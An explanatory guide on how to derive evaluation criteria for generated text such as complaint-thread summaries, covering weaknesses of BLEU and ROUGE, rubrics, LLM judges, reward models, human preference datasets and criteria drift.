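# How to encode task-specific criteria for generated text when no rubric or metric exists

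## The problem of judging text that has no metric

A generative task has many acceptable answers, and its output is free text or some other made object. Examples include summarising a document and drafting a reply to an angry tenant. Language models now do a great deal of this work, and anyone who wants to improve a model or compare two versions of it needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. For arithmetic, a program can compare the answer with a key. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading generated text, call a task "non-verifiable" when no exact programmatic check can settle whether an output succeeded. People judge such outputs all the time and often agree, but when nobody has written their standard down, it is difficult to put it into a form that a machine can apply to thousands of outputs.

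### Why counting shared words fails

The older solution is to have a person write a model answer, known as a reference, and to count how many words the output shares with it. BLEU (short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) began as a metric for machine translation. It works on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n*, usually from one to four, the program finds *p*ₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and then combines the shares:

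$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

*BP* is a brevity penalty, which drops below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, is based on recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Researchers often report either one as an F1 score, which averages recall with the share of the output that appears in the reference.

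Suppose the reference for a short complaint is "We charged her twice and she wants a refund today." One model generates "The customer paid double through our mistake and expects the money back by tonight." Another generates "We charged her twice and she wants no refund today."

The paraphrase is correct, but the only word it shares with the reference is "and". Its ROUGE-1 score is 0.08 out of 1, and its BLEU score is zero because no two adjacent words match. The sentence with "no refund" reverses what the customer wants, yet nine of its ten words match, and its ROUGE-1 score is 0.90. Its BLEU score is 0.71, the geometric mean of the shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match (9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7).

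Real summaries show the same problem. *References Matter* (2025) used three collections in which several people had summarised the same document, and scored each human summary against the others. A metric that measured quality should give these summaries high scores, but their average ROUGE-L scores fell between 25 and 29 out of 100. With a single reference per document, swapping one plausible set of references for another also often noticeably changed how BLEU and ROUGE ranked summarisation systems, except on a collection of extremely short summaries. Extra references made the rankings more stable, but on one collection of news articles, a common form of ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as a neural metric was with one.

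How well automatic metrics agree with human judgment depends heavily on the kind of text. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 metrics with human grades on seven sets of summaries, using a rank correlation from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). On news articles, ROUGE-L reached a tolerable 0.55. On long scientific papers, the correlation between BLEU and factual accuracy was −0.61, so more accurate summaries tended to get lower scores, though that set held only 17 papers. The patent summaries suggest one reason. Several older models copied long phrases or whole sentences from the patent, which earned high ROUGE scores but low marks for clarity from human readers. Metrics that compare meaning through a neural network did not reliably fix this. The popular BERTScore reached 0.53 on news but fell to −0.46 on government reports.

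ROUGE appeared in 79% of the recent summarisation papers that *References Matter* surveyed. It is quick to compute, and anyone can reproduce the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends BLEU only for tasks that have several diverse references and whose good outputs vary little, which excludes most generative tasks. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) lists factual consistency, organisation and instruction-following among the qualities that overlap scores often miss, all of which matter to most readers.

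### A manager who knows a good one

Suppose a broadband company has a complaints desk, where a duty manager decides whether to pay a refund, send an engineer, ring the customer, or leave the complaint until tomorrow. The manager has about a minute for each complaint thread, which may hold forty messages from the customer and half a dozen members of staff. The team wants a language model to summarise each thread. It has thousands of old threads, but nobody has summarised them, so there are no reference summaries for ROUGE to compare against. The team has no rubric either, and when asked what a good summary looks like, the manager says only that they know one when they see it.

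In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train systems on tasks where people can "recognize" the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. One task was a backflip by a simulated robot. A good backflip is hard to define with a formula, and a person can hardly demonstrate one for a robot whose body is unlike a human's, but almost anyone can watch two short clips and choose the better one. About an hour of these choices was enough to teach the robot.

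The manager is in a somewhat better position than those viewers. With some time, the manager could write a decent summary and probably give a few reasons for liking it. But those reasons might not be enough to judge summaries of the next hundred threads.

### Criteria, rubrics and judges

A criterion is one stated quality or requirement used to judge an output, such as "states what the customer is asking for". A rubric is a list of criteria, with weights or described levels where the task needs them. If every criterion is answered yes or no, the rubric is a checklist. Rubrics come from educational testing, where they let different teachers mark the same essay in the same way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, requires that criteria be in plain language, have some explicit relation to each other, be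 possible to judge separately, and be checks that another grader could repeat. An overall mark out of ten fails most of these tests, and the survey treats it as a forerunner of the rubric.

A judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a person. It receives the input, the output and usually some criteria as text, and returns a verdict. It appeals to a team like the one at the complaints desk largely because it needs no reference text.

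Judges and people can both work in two ways. In pointwise grading, the grader looks at one output on its own and gives it a mark, or a verdict on each criterion. In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two outputs for the same input and chooses the better. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people found them easier to give than scores in some domains. The ease has a price, which *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out with a simple formula. Let *z*ⱼ be 1 if an output meets criterion *j* and 0 if it does not, and let *w*ⱼ be the weight of that criterion. The score of the output is then

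$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose the complaints team settled on three criteria: the summary states what the customer wants (weight 3), gives any deadline that staff have promised (weight 2), and has no spelling mistakes (weight 1). Summary A states the request and is spelt correctly but omits the deadline, so it scores 4/6. Summary B gives the deadline and is spelt correctly but doesn't state what the customer wants, so it scores 3/6. From these pointwise verdicts, the team can work out that A beats B and also see that A lacks the deadline, which may be exactly the fault they have to fix. They could not identify that fault if they knew only that A beat B.

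Pairwise comparison still has the large advantage that it works before any criteria exist, so this team's manager can choose between A and B now.

### Four places to keep a standard

A machine can apply a standard of quality only if the standard is recorded in some form. It can be recorded in written criteria, human labels on outputs, example outputs, or the weights of a model fitted to people's choices. These forms differ in how much effort they take to create and in whether a person can read and correct them.

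Written criteria take expert time at the start, but anyone can then read them and change a bad line. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics. Each took about 18 minutes and cost $29.50, while a language model wrote rubrics for the same project at about two cents each. *LexRubric* (2026) reports a higher cost for expert rubrics and reference answers on 872 legal questions, roughly $154,000 or $177 per question, with three experts working on each question in turn.

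But both projects wrote a new rubric for every case. A rubric for a whole task takes much less work, because people write it once and apply it to every output. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers using only about ten written principles in place of human labels of harm. They did this partly so that developers could change the objective faster, by editing the principles instead of collecting new labels.

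Written criteria are limited to what people have put into words. The clinicians said patients' emotional content was among the hardest judgments to turn into criteria. People's criteria also tend to change as they grade outputs, an effect known as criteria drift, so a team that writes a rubric before looking at any summaries will probably need to revise it.

A human label is a grade, a pass/fail mark or a choice that a person gives to an output or a pair of outputs. Each label takes a little time, and a person can read or correct any one label and still be unable to see the standard that the labels add up to. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each a second or two long. Comparing two summaries of a forty-message thread takes much longer, because the manager has to read both summaries and, to catch an error like "no refund", at least part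 of the thread. Bai and colleagues note that training a model on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels or more, and that "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information". If the manager's standard changes, somebody has to find the labels that no longer fit and redo them.

Example outputs can serve as supervised targets, which a model is trained to reproduce. They cost the most per item, and although a person can read and rewrite each one, they have to guess which of its features matter. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents gather information from the web and lay it out in documents, estimates from edit logs that a person needs about three hours to make one example document. At $15 an hour, paying one worker per task would cost $4,950 for all 110 tasks. A complaint summary might take only ten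 minutes to write, but a few thousand would still take one employee months.

The examples may also not be good enough. In *References Matter*, three graduate students graded summaries without knowing who or what had written them, and they typically scored those from four language models slightly higher than the human ones. Those models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. A team that pays its staff to write target summaries may therefore be teaching the generator, the model whose summaries it wants to improve, to write slightly worse than it already does.

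The last place for the standard is the weights of a reward model, which learns from people's choices to give any new output a single score. This requires the choices and a training run. It is the most direct route for a manager who can choose but cannot explain, since they don't have to give a reason. But nobody can read the standard in the weights. If the model has learned to score long summaries higher, for example, the team has no line of text to delete and can correct it only by collecting more choices and training again.

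A standard often moves from one of these places to another. Bai and colleagues started with written principles, had a language model use them to choose between pairs of answers, fitted a second model to those choices, and trained the assistant on its scores. This moved the standard from a short list anyone could read into model weights that nobody can read. The complaints team has no written principles to start from, only a manager who can look at two summaries and pick the better one.

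## Why helpfulness, relevance and coherence change from task to task

Relevance, coherence and helpfulness each cover different tests in different tasks. Researchers have graded machine-written text under headings like these for decades, and the complaints team could quickly turn the three words into a rubric, but it would still have to decide what a grader should look for in a complaint summary.

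### One word, different tests

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked people to grade machine-written news summaries on four scales from 1 to 5, and researchers still use their definitions. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) asked people to grade single chat replies. *USR* has no scale called coherence or relevance, and its nearest equivalents measure something else.

| Quality | News summary | Chat reply |
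|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The sentences build on one another into an organised whole | Nearest scale, "Maintains Context": the reply is a valid continuation of the conversation |
| Relevance | The summary selects the important content and leaves out repetition and excess | Partly "Maintains Context" (staying on topic), partly "Uses Knowledge" (using a fact supplied with the conversation) |
| Fluency | Each sentence is grammatical and free of formatting errors | Nearest scale, "Natural": a person would naturally say this |
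| Consistency | The article supports every statement | No scale |
| Helpfulness | No scale | No scale; "Overall Quality" records a general impression |

One of Mehri and Eskenazi's examples shows how much the two versions of coherence differ. A speaker asks about star signs, and the reply is that it's funny the Soviet Union sent a spacecraft to Venus. The reply gets the top mark for naturalness and the bottom mark for context. It could hardly fail on the news scale, because a single sentence has no other sentences to build on.

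Relevance also depends on the kind of source. News writers put the important facts first, so LEAD-3, a program that copies the first three sentences of an article, scored 4.14 out of 5 for relevance in *SummEval*, close to the best system's 4.27. It would do badly on a complaint thread, where the opening messages may describe a fault that an engineer has already fixed, and the customer's current demand is near the end.

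The definition of a criterion can change even when its name and the dataset stay the same. Fabbri and colleagues counted capitalisation errors as a fault in fluency, but *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) includes a prompt for grading the *SummEval* summaries with a language model that excludes capitalisation from fluency. Such changes can affect results. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) examined the prompts of G-Eval, a method of grading text with a language model. G-Eval's fluency prompt used a three-point scale, while the human graders had used five points, and it described fluency differently. When ChatGPT wrote an analysis before each grade, this mismatch significantly lowered the correlation between its grades and the human ones.

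### A history of inconsistent names

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people had evaluated generated text. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 different names. Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by what the raters had apparently judged and found 71 distinct criteria. Papers also used the same name, such as "readability", for different qualities.

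The figure of 71 is rough. The papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations and didn't give the question raters answered for 311, so Howcroft and colleagues often had to infer what had been measured. When nine of them separately classified ten papers using a late draft of their guidelines, their agreement on the criteria was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Chatbot research had similar problems. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) counted more than 27 criteria, and only a few papers used exactly the same set. "Fluency" was the second most popular criterion, but nearly half of its uses meant grammaticality or naturalness.

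In *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) warned that it was generally unclear which evaluations could be compared, and proposed a system for classifying them. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) built on this with a form where researchers record, for each criterion, what type of quality it measures, which aspect of the output it concerns (its content, for example), and whether the rater judges the output on its own or against something else. The last distinction separates the two versions of coherence in the table. A rater can judge whether a news summary is well organised by reading only the summary, but must also read the conversation to judge "Maintains Context".

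Better classification hasn't produced a single set of criteria for every task. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract evaluation criteria from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the criteria using a later taxonomy by Belz and others, and had to add six categories to its 111. In dialogue research, the criteria most strongly associated with human evaluation were engagingness and appropriateness. When a language model was the judge, researchers also prioritized helpfulness and the absence of toxicity. Engagingness matters little in a summary for a duty manager who has a minute to spend on each thread.

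### The reader and the purpose

The duty manager and an investigator at the broadband company would both ask for a "relevant" summary of the same thread, but they need different things from it. The duty manager wanted the customer's request and the deadline at the top. An investigator checking whether staff broke a promise to the customer would want to know who promised what and on which date, and would be happy to read a full page.

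Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, a benchmark for adapting answers to individual users, express this kind of difference in a formula. They assume that a response has a very large number of attributes, such as the amount of jargon or the use of analogies, and that only a few of them matter for a given task. For each attribute *j* that matters, the user has a preferred value *v*ⱼ (a lot of jargon, say, or very little) and a weight *w*ⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. A grader then gives the response *r* a mark *g*ⱼ of up to 5 for how well it fits the preferred value:

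$$\text{PrefAlign} = \sum_j w_j \, g_j(r, v_j)$$

A complaint summary can be scored on how well it puts the request and deadline first and how well it records who promised what. A two-line summary might score 5 on the first attribute and 1 on the second, while a dated timeline might score 2 and 5. If a manager weights the attributes 0.8 and 0.2, the two-line summary wins by 4.2 to 2.6. If an investigator has the opposite weights, the timeline wins by 4.4 to 1.8. The two readers could therefore rank the summaries differently even if they agreed on every individual score.

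One person's preferences can also reverse. In Li and colleagues' example, a woman wants technical terms when studying for an exam but plain words during her own medical emergency. This is plausible, but the benchmark assumes it and uses simulated users, so it isn't evidence that real people behave this way. Their check with three human annotators is more informative. The annotators marked which attributes were relevant to each of 20 scenarios, and their agreement was only moderate (0.463). So even before grading anything, people may disagree about which criteria to include.

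Language models also had trouble adapting. Li and colleagues let 21 models ask each simulated user up to five questions before answering. The models asked 1.42 questions on average, and in 29% of cases the adapted answer suited the user less well than a generic one.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, tried to predict what matters from the instruction alone. They defined 25 features, including conciseness and vividness, and trained classifiers to pick the likely ones for each new instruction, though they note that the predictions can be inaccurate. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would fail at the complaints desk, because the manager and the investigator might both type "summarise this thread" but need different summaries.

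### Criteria that pull against each other

The safest way for a summariser to avoid an error like "no refund" is to copy whole sentences from the thread. But four sentences written by three people on different days make a confusing summary. Fabbri and colleagues' grades show this conflict between consistency and coherence. NEUSUM and BanditSum, two systems that select sentences from the article, averaged 4.98 and 4.99 out of 5 for consistency but only 3.22 and 3.28 for coherence. GPT-2, an early language model that wrote its own sentences, scored higher for coherence, at 3.63, but only 3.40 for consistency.

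Systems can avoid this conflict. LEAD-3 also copies, but its three sentences were already next to each other in the article, and it scored 4.16 for coherence. BART, one of the best systems that wrote their own text, scored 4.18 for coherence and 4.94 for consistency. These systems all date from 2019 or earlier, and a current model can probably write a complaint summary that is both accurate and well organised.

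Better models won't remove every conflict, though. The manager has a minute to read the summary, and each extra detail makes it more complete but slower to read. *SummEval*'s relevance scale rewards important content and penalises excess in a single score. A complaint summary that scores 3 for relevance might have left out the deadline, or it might have included three staff apologies that the manager didn't need. These faults need opposite fixes, and the score doesn't show the team which one the summary has.

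### Competent raters disagree

Three experts who had written about summarisation and five crowd workers graded each of the 1,600 summaries in *SummEval*. After the first round, the experts' agreement was 0.41, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49. The experts then reviewed their largest disagreements, this time able to see each other's grades, and their agreement rose to 0.71. Some of the rise came from correcting obvious mistakes, but some may have come from conformity, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. After this second round, the experts disagreed most about relevance and coherence.

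*OpeNLGauge* (2025), an evaluation method that uses open-weight language models, notes that what a summary should include is sometimes ambiguous, which makes relevance harder to judge than consistency, which a rater can check against the source. The paper also describes coherence as involving cohesion, consistency and relevance, so two raters who notice the same fault may record it under different criteria.

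The experts' and crowd workers' average grades were almost uncorrelated. One factually correct summary contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. In general, the crowd workers' grades were similar across all four scales, perhaps because their overall impression of a summary influenced each one. A rubric with four criteria is of little use if raters don't distinguish between them.

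Mehri and Eskenazi took more care to prevent this. Their six raters were dialogue researchers who received detailed instructions with examples, tried them on a small batch, and discussed the results before the full round. On one of the two sets of conversations, the average correlation between raters was 0.71 for "Uses Knowledge", a yes/no question about a fact they were shown, but only 0.49 for "Natural".

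The raters also weighted the qualities differently. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression for each rater to predict the overall grade from the five specific ones. One rater emphasized naturalness, and another paid more attention to the use of knowledge. Yet the raters' overall grades on these conversations correlated at 0.72, slightly higher than their grades for any specific quality. The raters gave the overall grade last, with instructions to base it on their other answers, so the figure doesn't show how well they would have agreed if asked only for an overall grade.

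Two experienced duty managers could disagree in the same way about a summary that gives the deadline but leaves out the customer's threat to contact the regulator. Both might notice what it includes and what it omits. One might still call it good because it gives the deadline they need to plan the day, while the other, who once had to answer the regulator's questions, might call it bad. An average of their grades would not reflect either manager's standard.

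### What people's choices reward

Researchers chose the criteria described so far before anyone graded. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead searched seven existing datasets of preference pairs for the features that distinguished the preferred responses. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one people preferred. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

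Movva and colleagues' method has three steps. In the first, an embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features, here about four out of 32 for each pair. Because so few features are active at once, each one tends to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when B does. This step doesn't use people's choices between the responses.

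The second step puts the features into words. A language model reads five pairs of responses in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the difference, such as "uses emojis". The model is told to name concrete attributes, and the prompt gives "is helpful" as an example that isn't concrete enough. For 300 other pairs, another model then uses the description to decide which response has more of the feature. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these decisions correlate significantly with the feature's actual values.

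In the third step, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the choices:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z*ⱼ is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses, and σ converts any number into a probability. If β*ⱼ* is positive, people tend to choose the response with more of the feature. People also often favour longer answers, so without the word-count term, a feature that is common in long answers, such as headings, could seem to be preferred because of their length. Movva and colleagues also convert each result into a change in win rate, the percentage of comparisons that a response is expected to win.

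The first two steps produce what the paper calls measurable preferences, the ways in which the paired responses differ. The third finds the expressed preferences, the features that predict people's choices. A preference that isn't measurable can't be expressed. If the manager only sees pairs in which both summaries give the deadline or both omit it, no number of choices will show that the deadline matters.

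Some expressed preferences were common to all the datasets, such as a liking for direct, on-topic answers. Most were not:

- On Reddit, where votes on comments serve as the choices, informal language added 7 points to the win rate. Annotators in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and in PRISM tended to reject informality and jokes.
- PRISM's organisers encouraged conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. A neutral, formal tone added 9 points there. Asserting a definite opinion cost 8 points, but refusing to express one cost 14.
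- On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) added 19 points and refusing the request cost 31. Many of the refused requests were for toxic or sexual content. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request cost 14 points.

Any of these preferred features could count as "helpful" to somebody, so when Movva and colleagues asked three machine-learning researchers to rate 47 of them, they defined a helpful feature as one that would help a person studying the dataset understand what people prefer. This definition specified the reader and the purpose, which made it possible for the raters to judge helpfulness. Most of the raters called 41 of the 47 features helpful.

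The features explain a good part of people's choices, though how much depends on the dataset. Movva and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random pair that response A won above a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 over five datasets, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. On LMArena the two were close, at 0.700 and 0.716. On HH-RLHF the features reached only 0.587, against 0.789, so they miss most of what the reward model learned about those annotators' standard. This may be partly because the features describe only the responses, not the prompt.

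Some annotators for Community Alignment, another of the datasets, explained their choices in writing, and these explanations give some further support. A language model judged that 60% of them mentioned at least one feature active in the pair being compared, versus 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

Preferences also differed between annotators within a dataset. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting for this one preference in each annotator, using 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by about 1%.

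A reward model can learn these preferences even if its developers don't want it to. One model trained on LMArena's choices picked the right answer in 8.9% of cases on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the 1,000 choices in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other tests.

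### Different people or different responses?

The datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as in their annotators, so the contrasts between them might have little to do with what people want. Movva and colleagues' results partly support this objection. The annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions to start conversations about values, but the measurable preferences in the two datasets were quite different. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted for four responses with "diverse values", and they differed mainly in content.

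Sampling can explain why a preference appears in only some datasets, but it less easily explains why the same feature helps in one dataset and hurts in another. To test whether sampling accounted for these reversals, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark a set of general features in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset, leaving out any feature that was rare in that dataset. The reversals remained. For example, flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF.

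But a feature can be common in two datasets and still appear in response to very different prompts. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability counted against a response by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The pairs suggested that the annotators weren't hostile to the environment, but that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, which were about things like formal outfits or building a website. Jokes may likewise suit the questions people post on Reddit better than those in HH-RLHF. To tell whether a difference in preferences comes from the annotators or the prompts, researchers would have to show the same pairs to both groups of annotators.

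All of these results are correlations. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any feature causes people to choose a response. Their regression controls for only one other difference between responses, word count, so an informal answer might lose because it is also less accurate.

LMArena visitors' liking for headings and bold type is weak evidence about what belongs in a complaint summary, whether the visitors have different tastes from the duty manager or just saw different kinds of text. The complaints team needs the people who will use the summaries to compare summaries of the team's own threads, and those summaries have to differ in ways that might matter.

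## Finding the criteria by grading real outputs

A manager who can't describe a good summary can usually recognise a bad one and, with some effort, say what is wrong with it. The manager can grade a batch of real summaries and explain their faults, which the team then turns into the criteria for a rubric. Later, the team can use the same grades to check how well the criteria work.

### From objections to criteria

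To get a varied batch, the team should pick short and long threads, including both open and settled complaints, and summarise them with several prompts and more than one model. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models. One of them, who works on summaries for law enforcement, tries a model by hand and then generates a larger batch with varied prompts, settings and models. Another showed colleagues an imperfect prototype so that they would see its errors. The complaints team could include an older, weaker model for the same reason.

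The manager then grades each summary good or bad and writes a sentence explaining what is wrong with each bad one. The grade alone is of limited use. A practitioner in legal research told van der Maden and colleagues that thumbs up or down revealed little, because an answer could go wrong in several very specific ways.

Writing the reason is also the hardest step. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues (2025) gave six people, most of them software engineers, 50 responses from a chatbot that takes patients' details at a hospital. Participants could easily pick out bad responses but struggled to explain why they were bad. One picked out a response containing the words "it sucks" but could say little more than that responses shouldn't be like that. Participants often reasoned by comparison, so it may help to show the manager a better summary of the same thread beside the bad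 one and ask what the bad one lacks.

After twenty or so summaries, the manager's notes might include "doesn't say she wants a refund", "asks for an engineer, but that was last week" and "no idea what he's after". All three concern the customer's current request, so the team can group them under one criterion, "States what the customer is asking for now". Not every note needs its own criterion. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), eight domain experts used Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria by comparing texts with one another. The experts deleted few of its criteria, and most of those were too specific or overlapped with others. One expert removed a criterion about indemnity clauses because it applied to a single lease. Another, who was grading essays, dropped "Addresses Both Sides" because separate criteria already covered the positives and the negatives.

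Once the criteria are written down, the manager regrades the earlier summaries against each of them, and some of the first grades will change. The team then moves on to new summaries and stops when a batch adds no new reasons. This stopping rule finds common faults but can easily miss rare ones, especially when the batch is small. A fault that occurs in 5% of summaries has a 36% chance of not appearing in a batch of 20 and a 5% chance of not appearing in a batch of 60. If a rare fault would be serious, such as telling the manager that a customer wants no refund when she does, the team should write a criterion for it even if nobody has seen it happen.

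Many practitioners already do a looser version of this. Twelve of the 19 in van der Maden and colleagues' study began with informal tests they called "vibe checks", and 14 said they worked out what to evaluate from users' feedback, experts' comments or their own reactions. One kept a long list of "quality markers" and described the work as trying to "dissect my vibing". Most had not yet turned their methods into a repeatable routine.

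### Criteria drift

The manager has to regrade because grading changes the standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this effect "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (April 2024), after watching nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen. In EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the prompt the user wants to evaluate. The user can edit these criteria, and GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each one, either as short programs or as instructions for a judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs with a thumbs up or down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those marks.

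The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks. In the task they were offered, a model had to extract up to three well-known people or other entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. Two had chosen to grade some outputs before seeing any suggested criteria, and both found this very useful. Another, who hadn't, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

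Shankar and colleagues saw two kinds of drift in the same five people. The participants added new criteria when they saw an unfamiliar type of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output in which even one extracted entity wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns, so a criterion's pass mark can change even when its wording stays almost the same.

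Both could happen at the complaints desk. The manager might add the criterion "mentions any threat to contact the regulator" after reading a summary that left one out. They might also start by failing every summary that gives no exact date for a promised repair, then relax that rule after reading a dozen threads in which staff promised only "by the end of the week".

One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice marked an output as bad, despite not believing it was, to be consistent with earlier grades. Grades like these look reliable, but they reflect a standard the grader no longer holds. A team avoids them by telling the manager that earlier grades can change.

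Later studies mostly confirm the effect. Before building Attune, Chopra and colleagues watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores, and most discovered criteria gradually as they read. Three members of that team, including Shankar, had also worked on EvalGen. Gebreegziabher and colleagues, who had not, found that their six participants also added and redefined criteria as they reviewed a chatbot's responses.

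The amount of drift seems to depend on the working conditions. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) follows a chatbot project in which experts saw outputs next to a judge's scores. Their criteria became more descriptive, but they made only minor edits because they couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores. The eight experts who used Attune started with criteria derived from the whole collection of texts and also changed little, adding only a few criteria. Perhaps a broad sample leaves less to discover, or people readily accept a plausible list from a tool.

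Drift may never end. Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled their participants' criteria, because the criteria depended on which outputs each person saw. Their sessions were too short to test this. If they are right, the complaints team will have to grade a new batch of outputs whenever it changes its model or prompt.

### Criteria from experts, users and models

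People who take their criteria from a model's outputs may also take on that model's habits. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* by collecting people's criteria before and after they saw outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had been helped by a dietitian or a tutor. Each person read three prompts from one field, such as a woman with Crohn's disease asking for dietary advice, and spent about ten minutes per prompt writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three models' answers and spent about 15 minutes revising the list. Five language models did the same exercise.

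The experts wrote criteria that went well beyond the prompt. One dietitian, before seeing any answer, required that a recommended cereal have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. Lay users cared more about whether they could follow and use the answer, and asked for plain language, bullet points or foods within their budget. The models' criteria mostly restated the prompt in general terms, such as requiring the advice to be "clear" and "actionable".

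All of the groups kept writing criteria after reading the answers, which supports the finding of drift. They often wrote criteria in response to faults. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable before seeing any answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. They could probably have said in advance that patients need to understand the advice, but they only wrote it down after reading a confusing answer.

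The groups' lists also became more alike, because everyone wrote criteria about features that the answers happened to have. When one answer opened by saying whether a cereal was a good choice, an expert made that a requirement. The models did this most and, unlike the people, added no criteria for what was missing or wrong. Their criteria sometimes contradicted the experts', as when a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step but a model's criterion favoured a breakdown of the steps that followed. The models were from 2024 and had deliberately simple instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model can write a rubric.

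Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real drift and how much is overfitting, which means matching a few examples so closely that the result fails on new ones. They recommend that experts write criteria from the task alone before seeing any output, then review outputs if there is time. A team can combine this with the seemingly conflicting suggestion of the EvalGen participant who wanted everybody to read 20 examples first. The duty manager could spend ten minutes listing what a summary must include, keep that list, and then start grading. The team can then see which criteria came from the manager's knowledge of the job and which came from the summaries, and can try the second group on summaries from a different model. Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether a judge using the experts' early criteria would agree better with people, so their study can't show that this order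 gives better results.

### Learning or inconsistency?

When the manager changes a grade, they may have learned something about what a summary needs, or they may just be grading inconsistently. To tell which, the team can slip some earlier summaries into a later batch and have the manager grade them again without seeing the old grades. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes this test-retest method as the standard way to measure a person's consistency, but warns that the extra work takes time and can itself make people careless or tired.

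Some label changes are noise. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase in research papers, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One kept 61 of the labels and the other kept 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. These changes nearly cancel out, which suggests inconsistent labelling, since a stricter or more lenient standard would shift most of them in the same direction.

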